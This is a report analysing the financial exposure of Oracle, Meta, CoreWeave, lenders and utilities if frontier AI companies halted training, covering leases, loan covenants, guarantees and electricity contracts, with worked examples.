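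Oracle says demand remains strong even for older chips, and in September it reported renewing contracts for four-year-old chips at prices 20 percent above the original deals. If only OpenAI halted training, Oracle could probably find other customers for the computing OpenAI gave up. Anthropic, for example, has been paying extra for short-term computing. In a joint halt, Anthropic would have idle chips of its own, and the 20 percent premium would be a poor guide to what Oracle could charge.

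### If OpenAI stopped paying

Oracle signed the leases, so it would still owe rent if OpenAI defaulted. Oracle warns in its annual report that it could be "locked into multi-year commitments for excess data center space" if a key customer can't pay. Oracle's shareholders would take the first loss. Its landlords and bondholders would lose money only if Oracle itself could not pay, and the landlords' banks would lose money after them.

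Oracle has reduced its exposure by asking some customers to pay in advance or bring their own chips. Oracle (2026) reported that the prepaid and customer-supplied portions of its large AI contracts totaled $75 billion by June 2026. These arrangements spare Oracle from borrowing to buy chips for customers who may later fail to pay. But they would help little with rent during a long halt, because Oracle has often spent a prepayment on equipment by the time the customer uses the computing, and it may not be free to rent out chips its customers own.

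Oracle also has an older business to rely on. It had revenue of $19.3 billion in the quarter to the end of August (Oracle, 2026). Cloud infrastructure, which rents out computing, brought in $7.4 billion. The other $11.9 billion came from software, cloud applications, services and hardware, which have little to do with frontier training.

A rough calculation shows how much of the lease costs that business could cover. It assumes that all of Oracle's new leases have started and that cloud infrastructure earns nothing, which is much harsher than a default by OpenAI alone. The other figures are four times those for the August quarter.

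| Oracle without cloud infrastructure revenue | Per year |
|---|---|
| Revenue from everything else | $48 billion |
| Research, sales, administration, services and hardware costs | −$24 billion |
| Interest | −$6 billion |
| Rent on old and new leases | −$20 billion to −$24 billion |
| Balance | −$2 billion to −$6 billion |

The table leaves out the cost of delivering software and cloud applications, which Oracle reports together with its infrastructure costs. It also leaves out taxes, electricity, dividends and new equipment. But the $24 billion includes about $4 billion of pay in shares, which uses no cash. The actual shortfall would probably be larger than the one in the table. Oracle held $37 billion in cash and securities at the end of August, though, so it could very likely pay its rent through a twelve-month halt.

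Repaying its debts would be harder. Oracle owed $125 billion in notes and other borrowings, of which $7.6 billion fell due within a year. It normally relies on new borrowing and share sales to pay for its expansion. In July 2026, S&P Global Ratings cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. Another cut would make its debt speculative-grade, which some investors can't hold.

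Investors were already worried about Oracle's debt in the autumn. On October 19, a quote for insuring it against default for five years reached 295 basis points, or about $295,000 a year for every $10 million of debt. *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* (Peck, 2026) reports that Oracle bonds due in 2055 traded at 77 cents on the dollar in September. Long-dated bonds can also trade at a discount because interest rates have risen. Oracle's bank credit line also requires a measure of its earnings to stay at least three times its net interest. The ratio was roughly seven in the August figures, but it would fall well below three in the scenario in the table. Oracle had not drawn on the credit line at the end of May, so the main effect of a breach would be the loss of up to $10 billion of emergency borrowing.

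Oracle could save a large amount in a halt by cutting its capital spending. It spent $28.5 billion on buildings and equipment in the August quarter, more than the $23.1 billion of cash from its operations, of which $11.4 billion was customer prepayments. Oracle says it can adjust the timing of certain discretionary spending. If it stopped ordering equipment when OpenAI stopped training, its cash position might improve for a few months. It could not cancel all of its spending, because after May it signed another $19 billion of unconditional commitments for cloud infrastructure assets over five years.

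### A building that is not ready

Oracle has tried to protect itself from paying rent on a site that might open late. In September 2026 it sent a force majeure notice to the developer of Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which Prior (2026) describes as a 2.45-gigawatt campus for OpenAI. BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) reports that the developer is a unit of Blue Owl and that the notice cited delays in securing power. The state land commissioner had also rejected part of the project's plans that summer.

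Oracle's force majeure notice does not end the lease. According to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*, Oracle wanted protection from rent payments if construction delays pushed back the planned 2028 opening. Oracle said that it was not leaving and that the project was on schedule. Peck quotes RBC Capital Markets' view that Oracle's assessment of the risk had "shifted enough to warrant legal cover."

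About 20 banks had lent the developers roughly $18 billion in 2025, relying on Oracle's promise to lease the site. If a late opening delayed Oracle's rent, the developers would have to pay interest for longer before receiving any rent. They would probably have to draw on their reserves or ask the banks for more time.

Oracle sometimes takes on part of this risk. For another lease that has not yet commenced, it guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of the landlord's borrowing, which was due in September 2026. Such a guarantee can cost Oracle money before it owes any rent.

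A training halt would give Oracle a weaker argument than a power shortage, which would prevent the developer from delivering a working data center. In a halt, the developer could still deliver the building on time, and the only problem would be that OpenAI had less use for it. Oracle would be in a stronger position if a government stopped construction as well as training, because the building would then be late and the rent might start later.

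### How Meta financed Hyperion

In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl formed a joint venture to develop Hyperion. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Represents Blue Owl on Joint Venture with Meta* (2025) puts the cost at about $27 billion for the data center buildings and the infrastructure for power, cooling and connectivity. It doesn't mention chips, so Meta presumably pays for those separately.

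According to Converge Digest, Blue Owl's funds own 80 percent of the venture and contributed $7 billion in cash. Meta owns the other 20 percent, contributed the land and the unfinished buildings, and manages the construction. It also received a one-time payment of $3 billion, so it got some of its money back before the campus opened.

Much of the investors' money is borrowed. A special-purpose vehicle on Blue Owl's side sold bonds privately to PIMCO, a large bond investor, and a few others. Press reports at the time put the bonds at about $27 billion, roughly the cost of the whole development. That would leave little of the owners' money to absorb losses before the bondholders lost anything. Once Hyperion opens, Meta will pay rent to the joint venture, the venture will pass most of it to its owners, and the vehicle will use Blue Owl's share to pay the bondholders.

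Meta's leases cover the whole campus but have an initial term of only four years, with options to extend. According to Bisnow, a property news site, leases for data centers of this size typically run at least ten years. Bondholders could hardly expect to recover $27 billion from four years of rent, so they needed to know what would happen if Meta left.

Meta gave the joint venture a residual value guarantee that covers the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends a lease or does not renew it, and certain other conditions are met, it will pay the joint venture a capped sum that depends on what the campus is worth at the time. Meta says the short leases give it "long-term strategic flexibility" and the guarantee balances this in a cost-efficient way.

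The arrangement also makes Meta's commitments look smaller relative to Oracle's than they would be in actual payments. A tenant's accounts generally include rent only for the period it is reasonably certain to stay, so Hyperion may add four years of rent to Meta's published lease total, while each of Oracle's new leases adds 15 years or more.

CleanSpark, which is developing a data center for Meta, has a lower credit rating and could not borrow so easily. In September 2026 it had to offer investors big concessions to raise money, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. A strong tenant helps a developer borrow, but investors also have to trust the developer to finish the building.

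### What Meta would owe if it left

Suppose a lease at Hyperion is about to expire during a halt and Meta declines to renew. It pays rent until the last day of the term. After that the venture has to find out what the campus is worth without Meta, and Meta makes up the shortfall against the agreed sum, up to the cap:

*guarantee payment = the smaller of the cap and (agreed sum − value of the campus)*

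If the campus is worth more than the agreed sum, Meta pays nothing. The table uses invented numbers, with an agreed sum of $20 billion and a cap of $16 billion.

| Value of the campus | Shortfall | Meta pays | Left for investors to bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| $22 billion | none | nothing | nothing |
| $12 billion | $8 billion | $8 billion | nothing |
| $2 billion | $18 billion | $16 billion | $2 billion |

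The first row is possible if Meta halts alone and its rivals are still looking for space. The other rows are more likely in a joint halt, because Hyperion is a giant campus in rural Louisiana and the companies most likely to want it would have stopped training too. Investors would then rely on the guarantee when Meta's payment under it was largest. If the shortfall exceeded the guarantee's cap, the venture's owners, including Meta with its 20 percent stake, would lose money first, followed by the bondholders.

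Leaving might not save Meta money. If the rent is $2 billion a year, again an invented figure, and the extension lasts four years, staying costs $8 billion over that period, and Meta keeps a campus it can use again when the halt ends. Leaving costs $8 billion at once if the campus is worth $12 billion, and $16 billion if it is worth $2 billion. Weaker demand for data centers therefore raises the cost of leaving and gives Meta more reason to stay.

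Meta would almost certainly renew its lease if it expected a halt to last twelve months. The option not to renew becomes valuable only if Meta expects a much longer halt, or if it expects no halt but no longer needs the site. If it left, it would also have to move or sell the chips.

A halt in the next few years probably would not force Meta to choose whether to renew its Hyperion leases. The leases start only when construction is complete, and Bisnow expects construction to continue until 2030. Even if one building had opened at the start of 2027, its first four-year term would run until the start of 2031. During a halt in 2027 or 2028, Meta would owe rent only on the parts of the campus that had opened, and it might prefer to finish the rest more slowly. Slower construction would delay Meta's rent but not the interest on the bonds, so Blue Owl and the bondholders would have reason to object.

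The commitment for Hyperion's electricity is separate from the lease on its buildings. Some of the power will come from a new gas plant that the utility Entergy is building next to the site, and Meta's ability to leave the buildings does not determine who pays for the plant.

### Who pays in a twelve-month halt

The two deals come down to the following payments.

| Payment | Who pays whom | Can the payer walk away? |
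|---|---|---|
| Computing, about $60 billion in an average year | OpenAI pays Oracle | Probably not before the roughly five-year contract ends |
| Rent on Oracle's open data centers, about $4.4 billion in the year to May 2027 and rising | Oracle pays its landlords | Generally not for 15 to 19 years on the new leases |
| Rent on Project Jupiter, from 2028 | Oracle pays a Blue Owl unit | No, but Oracle may be able to delay payment if the site opens late |
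| Interest on Project Jupiter's loans | Developers pay about 20 banks | No |
| Rent on Hyperion, as buildings open | Meta pays the joint venture | Yes, after four years |
| Residual value guarantee | Meta pays the joint venture | Not if it leaves in the first 16 years and the conditions are met |
| Interest on Hyperion's bonds | Special-purpose vehicle pays PIMCO and others | No |

OpenAI's payment is by far the largest, and OpenAI is the least able to cover its payment from other income because it earns its money from AI. If it stopped training but kept serving its models, it could keep paying Oracle as long as its customers stayed and its cash lasted. In a full shutdown, it would depend almost entirely on its savings and investors to pay the $60 billion.

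If OpenAI defaulted, Oracle would be wise to try renegotiating before suing. A year of lower payments might cost it less than replacing a customer that accounts for almost half of its order book, especially if a joint halt left no other likely customer. Oracle would also have good reason to want OpenAI to resume training, though any other use of the computing would serve Oracle just as well if it earned enough to cover the bills.

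Meta sells advertising, and most of its revenue would continue during a training halt because its social networks would keep running, along with the existing models that choose which posts and ads people see. It could pay for an idle Hyperion out of profits that do not depend on the next frontier model. Shareholders might well complain about the waste, but Meta would not have to resume training to avoid defaulting on its lease.

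Oracle falls between the two. Its software business earns enough steady income to cover most of the rent for a year or two, but Oracle has signed leases for a much larger cloud business than it has now. In September 2025 it planned for cloud infrastructure revenue to grow from $18 billion in the year to May 2026 to $144 billion in the year to May 2030. The more of the new buildings that have opened when a halt begins, the smaller the share of the rent its software business can cover.

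Blue Owl has a stake in both arrangements. In New Mexico, it depends on Oracle being able to pay rent for many years. In Louisiana, it depends on Meta being willing to stay or to pay to leave. If OpenAI and Meta both halted training, Meta would probably be the safer tenant, even though its lease is shorter.

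## CoreWeave's loans and their covenants

CoreWeave rents computing to AI companies and has no software or advertising business to support it during a halt. It also has heavy debts. In the third quarter of 2026, its net interest expense was $846 million, about 23% of its $3.66 billion in revenue, and it had a net loss of $709 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

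CoreWeave often borrows through a subsidiary, against one group of chips and the contracts of the customers who use them. It has to publish the main loan agreements, though it can black out names and some terms. The agreements set out what lenders can do when a customer stops paying.

### A $3.1 billion loan, step by step

In May 2026 CoreWeave arranged a delayed-draw term loan, which a borrower takes in pieces as it needs the money. Under CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), the borrower is a special-purpose vehicle, CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, which may supply computing only under two customer contracts. It could draw up to $3.1 billion until September 30, 2026.

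The funding formula covers about 71 percent of the equipment's cost, plus fees, and CoreWeave has to find the rest. The funding conditions include that the servers have been delivered to or near the site, that the data halls have live power, and that enough power is under contract to last as long as the customer's contract. These conditions make lenders less likely to pay for chips that have nowhere to run. They don't protect lenders against a halt, when the building and power would be ready but the customer might have no use for them.

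In return, the lenders have first claim on nearly everything the subsidiary owns, including its servers, customer contracts and bank accounts. They also have a claim on the subsidiary's shares. After a default, they could take over a working business with the right to collect customers' payments, which would usually be worth more than the used chips alone.

CoreWeave also guarantees the whole May loan, according to its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). It limited its guarantee of an $8.5 billion loan in March to specified "bad acts." If customers stopped paying, the March lenders would generally have to rely on the chips and contracts, while the May lenders could also pursue CoreWeave.

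Customers' payments go into a controlled account, and the subsidiary must spend the money in a fixed order.

| Order | What the cash pays for |
|---|---|
| 1 | Operating costs due within 60 days, including data center rent, electricity and insurance |
| 2 | Fees and legal costs of the banks that administer the loan |
| 3 | Interest |
| 4 | Scheduled principal |
| 5 | Topping up a cash reserve |
| 6 | A locked account, if a serious breach has given either side the right to end a customer contract |
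| 7 | Other costs, including CoreWeave's management fee |
| 8 | CoreWeave, if the loan is in good order |

The subsidiary pays landlords and utilities before the lenders because the chips earn nothing without a building and power. It pays CoreWeave last, so CoreWeave would lose its income from the subsidiary well before the lenders missed a payment.

The subsidiary repays principal every month from October 2026 until the loan matures in November 2031. CoreWeave did not publish the repayment schedule, but equal installments on the full $3.1 billion would be $50 million a month. At that rate, the lenders would still be owed $2.65 billion if a halt began in July 2027, but only $850 million if it began in July 2030.

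### How small a shortfall breaches the loan

The main covenant sets a minimum debt service coverage ratio, which compares the subsidiary's income with its loan payments over the previous three months:

*coverage ratio = (cash received from customers − operating costs) ÷ (interest + scheduled principal)*

The ratio must be at least 1.35 at every monthly test. A second covenant requires a reserve, held in cash or as a bank letter of credit, equal to the next three months' interest plus the next month's principal.

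In an invented example, customers pay $400 million over three months, operating costs are $100 million and loan payments are $200 million. The ratio is (400 − 100) ÷ 200, or 1.5.

| Customer payments | Fall | Left after operating costs | Coverage ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | none | $300 million | 1.50 | Passes |
| $370 million | 7.5% | $270 million | 1.35 | Just passes |
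| $340 million | 15% | $240 million | 1.20 | Breach, though the lenders are still paid in full |
| $300 million | 25% | $200 million | 1.00 | Breach, with nothing to spare |
| $200 million | 50% | $100 million | 0.50 | Breach, and $100 million short |

A drop in payments of just over 7.5 percent would breach the covenant, but payments would have to drop by more than 25 percent before the subsidiary ran short of money for the loan. Lenders set the limit above 1 so that they can intervene while money is still coming in.

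The test measures cash received, regardless of how much computing customers use. If a customer halted training and left its chips idle but paid every bill on time, the ratio would stay at 1.5. The ratio would also be the same whether the customer's money came from inference, advertising or new investors.

If two customers each paid half of the $400 million and one stopped paying, the ratio would fall to 1.17 after one month. If $60 million of the $200 million in loan payments were interest, the required reserve would be about $107 million. Losing one customer would leave the subsidiary $33 million short each month, so the reserve would last about three months, or about one month if both customers stopped paying.

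### From a breach to a demand for the whole loan

CoreWeave can repair a breach of the coverage ratio by putting its own money into the subsidiary. In the example, $30 million would lift the ratio from 1.20 back to 1.35. CoreWeave can do the same within 30 days of a missed principal payment. The lenders can't demand early repayment on those grounds during the repair period. At first CoreWeave may do this as often as it likes, but later in no more than three months out of any four.

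The breach becomes an event of default if CoreWeave doesn't repair it in time. Lenders holding more than half of the loan can then choose whether to accelerate it, which makes the whole balance due at once, and whether to seize the collateral. Acceleration is automatic only in a bankruptcy.

Acceleration also brings a penalty. In the first year of the loan, which ends around May 2027, the penalty is roughly the present value of all the interest the lenders would have earned by 2031. In the second year it is 2 percent of the balance, or about $53 million on the $2.65 billion that might be owed in July 2027. A default early in 2027 would therefore cost CoreWeave far more than one that summer.

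The lenders can also treat it as an immediate default if the customer contracts end completely before they are due to expire. If the contracts are "suspended or enjoined" ("enjoined" means blocked by a court order), CoreWeave has 90 days to replace them with similar contracts from a comparable customer. The same terms apply to the data center leases.

An order to switch off a whole cluster might suspend a computing contract, and under this clause the loan could then go into default after 90 days even if the customer kept paying. An order to stop training probably wouldn't suspend the contract, because the customer could still use the chips for inference. In a joint halt, CoreWeave would have little chance of finding a comparable customer within the 90 days. If only one company halted, CoreWeave might well find one, and the loan agreement already has a procedure for approving a replacement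 customer under one of the contracts.

The cross-default clause is fairly narrow. It applies if other debts of more than $35 million owed by the borrower, its subsidiaries or its direct parent go unpaid at maturity or fall due early. A default elsewhere in the CoreWeave group would not trigger it directly.

A default on one loan could still lead to defaults on others through CoreWeave's guarantee. If the May lenders accelerated their loan, they could demand the balance from CoreWeave. If CoreWeave couldn't pay, its own creditors could act against it, and certain events at CoreWeave count as defaults under the May loan and possibly under other loans that it guarantees. The March loan's guarantee is limited, which reduces this risk but also limits what the March lenders can recover from CoreWeave.

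### What a customer's promise is worth

In the autumn of 2026, CoreWeave had a backlog of about $132.5 billion in work that customers had ordered but it had not yet delivered. Take-or-pay terms stop customers from canceling their orders when they no longer need the chips, but don't ensure that they can pay. If OpenAI or another AI company ran out of cash in a long halt, CoreWeave would have a strong legal claim against that company but no income from it, and CoreWeave's lenders would be in the same position with respect to CoreWeave.

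In July 2025, CoreWeave took out a $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for a long-term contract with OpenAI (CoreWeave, 2025). The lenders later changed the terms in CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026). One covenant in the amended loan compares what CoreWeave bills in months 1 to 3 with the cash it expects in months 13 to 15, "on a net 360 basis." This suggests that OpenAI has about 360 days to pay each bill, although it seems to have paid some upfront.

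If so, OpenAI could owe CoreWeave for most of a year's computing it had already used when a halt began. At an invented rate of $100 million a month, that would be about $1.2 billion before subtracting any upfront payment. CoreWeave would have to keep paying its own lenders in the meantime.

The same covenant, called the contract realization ratio, requires billings and receipts to reach at least 85 percent of the projected amount. The ratio would fall if a site opened late, because CoreWeave couldn't bill for computing it had not supplied. But unpaid bills count as much as paid ones, so the ratio might not reveal that a customer was in financial trouble. The coverage ratio should reveal that, but on this loan testing doesn't start until October 2027. Before then, the first sign of trouble could be the subsidiary's cash falling below the required minimum of $100 million.

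In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy the capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to its own customers, under an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. The order is worth less than 5 percent of CoreWeave's backlog and about half of the revenue it expects in 2026.

Nvidia's promise would probably do little at the start of a halt. A cluster that OpenAI has rented and left idle is already sold, so Nvidia would have no reason to pay for it. Nvidia might pay if OpenAI defaulted and CoreWeave ended the contract, because the capacity would then be unsold. In a joint halt, though, Nvidia would be losing chip sales while facing its own purchase orders. It would still have a reason to keep CoreWeave in business, because CoreWeave is a large customer and Nvidia invested another $2 billion in it in January 2026.

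### How lenders treated a late data center

In November 2025, CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast for the year because another company was late finishing a data center. On December 31, all the lenders on the OpenAI loan agreed to loosen its terms.

Until October 28, 2026, CoreWeave could repair breaches with its own money as often as it needed to. The contract realization ratio would use projections from a financial model that CoreWeave had delivered in November, presumably with the delay built in. The ratio would first be tested at the end of February 2026. The amendment also refers to a second change to the OpenAI order behind the loan, so OpenAI seems to have renegotiated as well.

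The lenders asked for closer supervision in exchange. CoreWeave had to send them monthly construction updates until May 2026 and try to have its on-site consultant confirm each one. Before making important changes to the customer contract, it also needed consent from a lead bank that still held a large enough share of the loan.

The lenders agreed to the amendment before CoreWeave had defaulted, and it could take effect only if no default existed. The amendment is good evidence that lenders will change a covenant when they expect a breach, but weaker evidence of what they do after one.

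The lenders had little reason to seize the collateral in December 2025. The project was late but still had a willing customer, and the lenders would have had to finish it themselves. Waiting a few months was likely to get them paid in full.

A halt would give lenders less reason to be patient, because they might not know when it would end and the customer might not want the computing afterward. But the collateral would be worth less in a joint halt, when every lender would be trying to sell chips to the same few buyers. Lenders would probably still prefer to renegotiate as long as the customer was paying something. They could ask for a higher interest rate, a larger reserve or more of CoreWeave's own money. If the customer had stopped paying and CoreWeave had no money left to put in, lenders would have little to gain by waiting.

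### Dearer money in 2026

CoreWeave's loans became more expensive during 2026. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) compares the three loans from that year. The margin on each loan is the interest lenders charge on top of SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing.

| Loan | Amount | Margin | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $2.6 billion | 4.00 points | OpenAI's contract and a guarantee from CoreWeave |
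| March 2026 | $8.5 billion | 2.25 points | Stronger customer contracts and an investment-grade rating |
| May 2026 | $3.1 billion | 4.50 points | Two customer contracts and a full guarantee from CoreWeave |
| August 2026 | $2.6 billion | 5.50 points | Contracts that end before the loan does, and a guarantee from CoreWeave |

Much of the difference reflects the risk of each loan. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) says that the customer contracts behind earlier loans of this type lasted until the debt matured. The August loan runs for about five years, and its contracts are shorter on average. Its lenders are relying on CoreWeave to renew those contracts or find new customers, much as Oracle's landlords rely on Oracle after its customers' contracts end. If the contracts expired during a halt, the customers could leave without breaching them.

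Lenders still wanted the August loan at that price. CoreWeave described the loan as "meaningfully oversubscribed" and said it had raised more than $30 billion since the start of the year. That figure includes share sales as well as debt, so CoreWeave had borrowed less than the total.

By November, CoreWeave had ruled out new unsecured debt for now (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Unsecured lenders have no collateral and depend on the company as a whole for repayment. One analyst called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business," even though it had just raised its revenue forecast.

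Lenders were still making large loans that autumn to borrowers with strong backing, but they had become more particular about who would pay if the tenant didn't. Banks and Blackstone arranged $63 billion for Anthropic's chips in October with support from Broadcom. CleanSpark had to make concessions to finance a data center for Meta, and Oracle's rating was one step above speculative grade.

CoreWeave needs a lot of outside money to keep growing. It planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, roughly three times its expected revenue of about $13 billion. Its customers have started to cover part of the gap by paying in advance. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that they advanced $2.1 billion in the third quarter and that CoreWeave expected $9 billion in prepayments.

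AI companies that had halted training would have little reason to pay early for more computing, so CoreWeave would lose customer prepayments just as lenders became more cautious about new loans. It could save money by building less, but only where it had not already committed to the spending. It would need spare cash to fix any breaches at its subsidiaries. If it had spent its reserves on expansion, it would be much closer to default than its coverage ratios had indicated before the halt.

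## Electricity contracts and minimum bills

Chips idled by a halt need very little power, but a buyer has usually agreed to pay for power whether or not the chips use it. The cost depends on whether the buyer can resell the power or avoid the charge, which varies considerably between contracts.

| Arrangement | What the buyer can resell or avoid | What it probably still owes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's nuclear power from Talen | It can use the power at other sites, and may be able to resell it | The contract price on a minimum volume |
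| AEP Ohio's data center tariff | The electricity, and up to 15% of the charge for delivering it | At least 85% of the delivery charge |
| Entergy's gas plants for Meta | Probably the fuel | The cost of the plants, for 15 years |
| Anthropic's dedicated gas power | Most of the fuel | Fixed payments for 20 years |

### Amazon's nuclear power from Talen

In 2025 Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 megawatts from Susquehanna, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania run by Talen Energy. The contract lasts through 2042, and Talen expects about $18 billion of revenue from it at full volume, according to Utility Dive.

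Talen's deliveries to Amazon rise from between 840 and 1,200 megawatts in 2029 to between 1,680 and 1,920 in 2032. Power Magazine reports that the contract includes minimum volumes, which rise over time and protect Talen if Amazon builds its data centers slowly. The lower figure for each year is presumably the minimum. If so, by building more slowly Amazon could cut its purchases by up to 360 megawatts, or 30 percent, in 2029, but by only 240 megawatts, or 12.5 percent, in 2032.

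Amazon's previous contract with Talen, from 2024, gave it more flexibility. Amazon's commitments for a planned 960-megawatt campus rose in steps of 120 megawatts. Amazon also had a one-time option to cap them at 480 megawatts, according to World Nuclear News' *Talen sells carbon-free data centre to Amazon cloud company*.

Electricity is easier to transfer to another user than an empty building, because everyone on the grid uses the same product. Under the 2025 contract, Talen supplies the power and a local utility delivers it. Talen can also supply Amazon's other sites in Pennsylvania, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*. If one site went idle, Amazon could use the power at another and buy less from other suppliers. Any power its sites couldn't use could be sold on the wholesale market run by PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern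 United States. The contract terms would determine whether Amazon or Talen kept the proceeds.

If Amazon kept them, it would lose only the gap between the two prices:

*loss on idle power = (contract price − market price) × electricity resold*

Talen's $18 billion contract with Amazon works out at about $63 per megawatt-hour if Amazon takes the full volume for 17 years. The real average is probably higher, since deliveries start below the full volume. For an example, suppose a data center draws a steady 100 megawatts, or 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, at a contract price of $75 per megawatt-hour. The market prices in the example are invented.

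| Market price per megawatt-hour | Owed to the generator | Income from resale | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $65.7 million | $78.8 million | None (a gain of $13.1 million) |
| $75 | $65.7 million | $65.7 million | None |
| $50 | $65.7 million | $43.8 million | $21.9 million |
| $30 | $65.7 million | $26.3 million | $39.4 million |
| No resale allowed | $65.7 million | None | $65.7 million |

At a market price of $50, the buyer recovers two-thirds of its bill, which counts as avoided spending. The remaining $21.9 million shortens its cash runway but is not an added cost of the halt.

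The buyer might recover more by selling capacity, a promise to have power available when the grid needs it, which generators sell separately from the electricity. In *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (2026), Talen Energy announced a sale of capacity from another of its power stations for about $100 million a year, starting in 2029. At that rate, 100 megawatts would bring in about $13 million a year and reduce the $21.9 million loss to less than $9 million. But Amazon might not have the right to sell the capacity.

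These prices reflect competition among data centers for power. If Amazon alone had idle chips, it could probably sell its surplus power at close to the going rate. In a joint halt, many data centers on the same grid would cut their demand at once, and the market price would fall when Amazon had the most power to sell.

Even so, unused electricity costs far less than idle chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the chips, servers and networking for a 100-megawatt campus cost about $2.8 billion, or $560 million a year over five years. The whole annual power bill in the example is about an eighth of that yearly cost.

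### Ohio's 85 percent minimum

A data center's owner also has to pay for the lines and substations that bring in the power, and it can't move them to another site. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) ordered the utility AEP Ohio to write special terms for data centers. The commission's chair said the terms would protect other customers, both households and industry (PUCO, 2025).

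The order covers new data centers larger than 25 megawatts. Each must pay a minimum monthly bill based on up to 85 percent of its reserved capacity, compared with 65 percent under the old terms, according to Vorys, a law firm. AEP Ohio can also base the minimum on the customer's highest demand in the previous 11 months, according to Utility Dive. A data center therefore could not cut its bill immediately by switching off its chips.

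AEP's minimum charge pays for the equipment that delivers power, although AEP describes it as 85 percent of the energy that customers sign up for. A data center in Ohio can buy its electricity from a separate supplier. If it buys at the market price as it goes, it can stop buying when its chips go idle. A data center with a fixed-price contract like Amazon's could lose money on that contract as well as on the minimum bill.

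Suppose the 100-megawatt data center is in Ohio, and delivery costs a hypothetical $10,000 per megawatt per month. It normally pays $12 million a year for delivery. With its chips idle, it would still owe $10.2 million, so a halt would save it $1.8 million. It can't resell the reserved capacity, which serves only that site, but another company could use the capacity by taking over the building.

The commitment can last 12 years, including up to four years for the data center to build up its use. Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent* reports that AEP Ohio bases its bills on 50 percent of the contracted load in the first year, then 65, 80 and 90 percent. A halt in the first year would therefore cost relatively little at first, but the percentage would keep rising on schedule even if the chips stayed idle.

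According to Data Center Frontier, a customer can end the contract early only after the eighth year, and must either give three years' notice or pay an exit fee worth three years of charges. In the example, the fee would be $30.6 million. A data center with four years left would otherwise owe $40.8 million, so leaving would save at most $10.2 million. The owner would also lose the grid connection, which could take years to replace. In a twelve-month halt, the owner would almost certainly pay the minimum bill and keep the site ready.

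AEP Ohio also requires more collateral from customers without strong finances. To avoid it, a data center needs credit ratings of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's, plus cash of more than ten times the collateral. Oracle's BBB- rating would be too low. A richer sponsor can provide the collateral if it also signs the contract. The collateral protects the utility if a customer fails during a halt, but it can tie up cash that the customer would need to survive the halt.

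The new terms seem to have discouraged many developers. News From The States reports that before the commission's order, developers had proposed 30,000 megawatts of projects beyond the 4,000 megawatts that AEP Ohio had already agreed to connect by 2030. AEP Ohio later said requests had fallen to about 13,000 megawatts. Some developers had probably asked for power in several places when asking cost little. The remaining projects are likely to be more serious, but their owners will find it harder to back out if a halt comes.

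### Entergy's gas plants for Meta

Meta's Hyperion campus needed new power stations as well as new lines. On August 20, 2025, Louisiana's utility regulators voted 4–1 to let Entergy build three gas plants costing $3.2 billion, according to The Lens. The plants will provide 2,262 megawatts. The Louisiana Public Service Commission's *August 20 2025 Minutes* (2025) list the case as one about "service to a single customer."

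Entergy will own the plants, and Meta will buy their power as a utility customer. If Hyperion went idle, Entergy could burn less gas or use the plants to supply other customers. Meta would probably save on fuel but still have to pay for the plants. The parties have said that Meta will pay the full cost of serving it.

Meta's electricity contract lasts 15 years, about half the usual life of a gas turbine, according to News From The States. The three gas plants cost about $141 million per 100 megawatts. If Entergy recovered that evenly over 30 years, about $71 million per 100 megawatts, or $1.6 billion in total, would remain unrecovered when Meta's contract ended.

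S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025) reports that consumer, environmental and industrial groups opposed the plan. Critics warned that if Meta left, other customers might have to pay the remaining cost of the plants. Logan Burke, a consumer advocate, also objected that the protections depended on an agreement between Entergy and Meta. Entergy had told regulators that it could change the agreement without their permission, as long as it notified them. Burke said that if Entergy did so, customers would have to hope that the commission made the company "eat the losses," which the commission had not done in the past.

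Entergy replied that the plants would still be useful without Meta. Entergy executive Larry Hand told BIZ Magazine they were "a gift paid for by Meta" that could replace power stations that will be old by 2041. Hand also doubted that Meta would spend more than $10 billion on a campus and then leave after 15 years.

Entergy's argument is reasonable if Louisiana needs the plants in 2041. But the state would get the plants free only if Meta had paid for all of them by then, and a 15-year contract would ensure that only if its charges recovered the cost faster than usual. The argument also became harder to apply in March 2026, when Entergy and Meta announced seven more gas plants with over 5,200 megawatts of capacity, because the resulting total of ten is a lot to absorb as replacements for an aging fleet.

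Entergy Louisiana and Meta estimated that their two agreements would bring other customers $2.65 billion in benefits over the life of the agreements (reported in Shreveport-Bossier Journal, *Entergy Louisiana, Meta announce massive expansion agreement*, 2026). Customers could receive less if a halt led Meta to leave early or pay less.

If a halt began in 2027 or 2028, Meta would still have most of its 15-year contract left and could easily afford the payments. Leaving the Hyperion buildings early would not end that contract. The greater danger for other customers is that a long halt might lead Meta to ask for lower payments. Entergy might agree in order to keep its largest customer, and regulators would then have to decide who would pay the difference.

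Other customers are responsible for at least $470 million of the cost of a new transmission line, while Meta is paying $1.2 billion for substations and other grid upgrades, according to The Hayride's *Louisiana regulators approve infrastructure upgrades to handle Meta data center*. The other customers will owe their share whether or not Meta uses the line.

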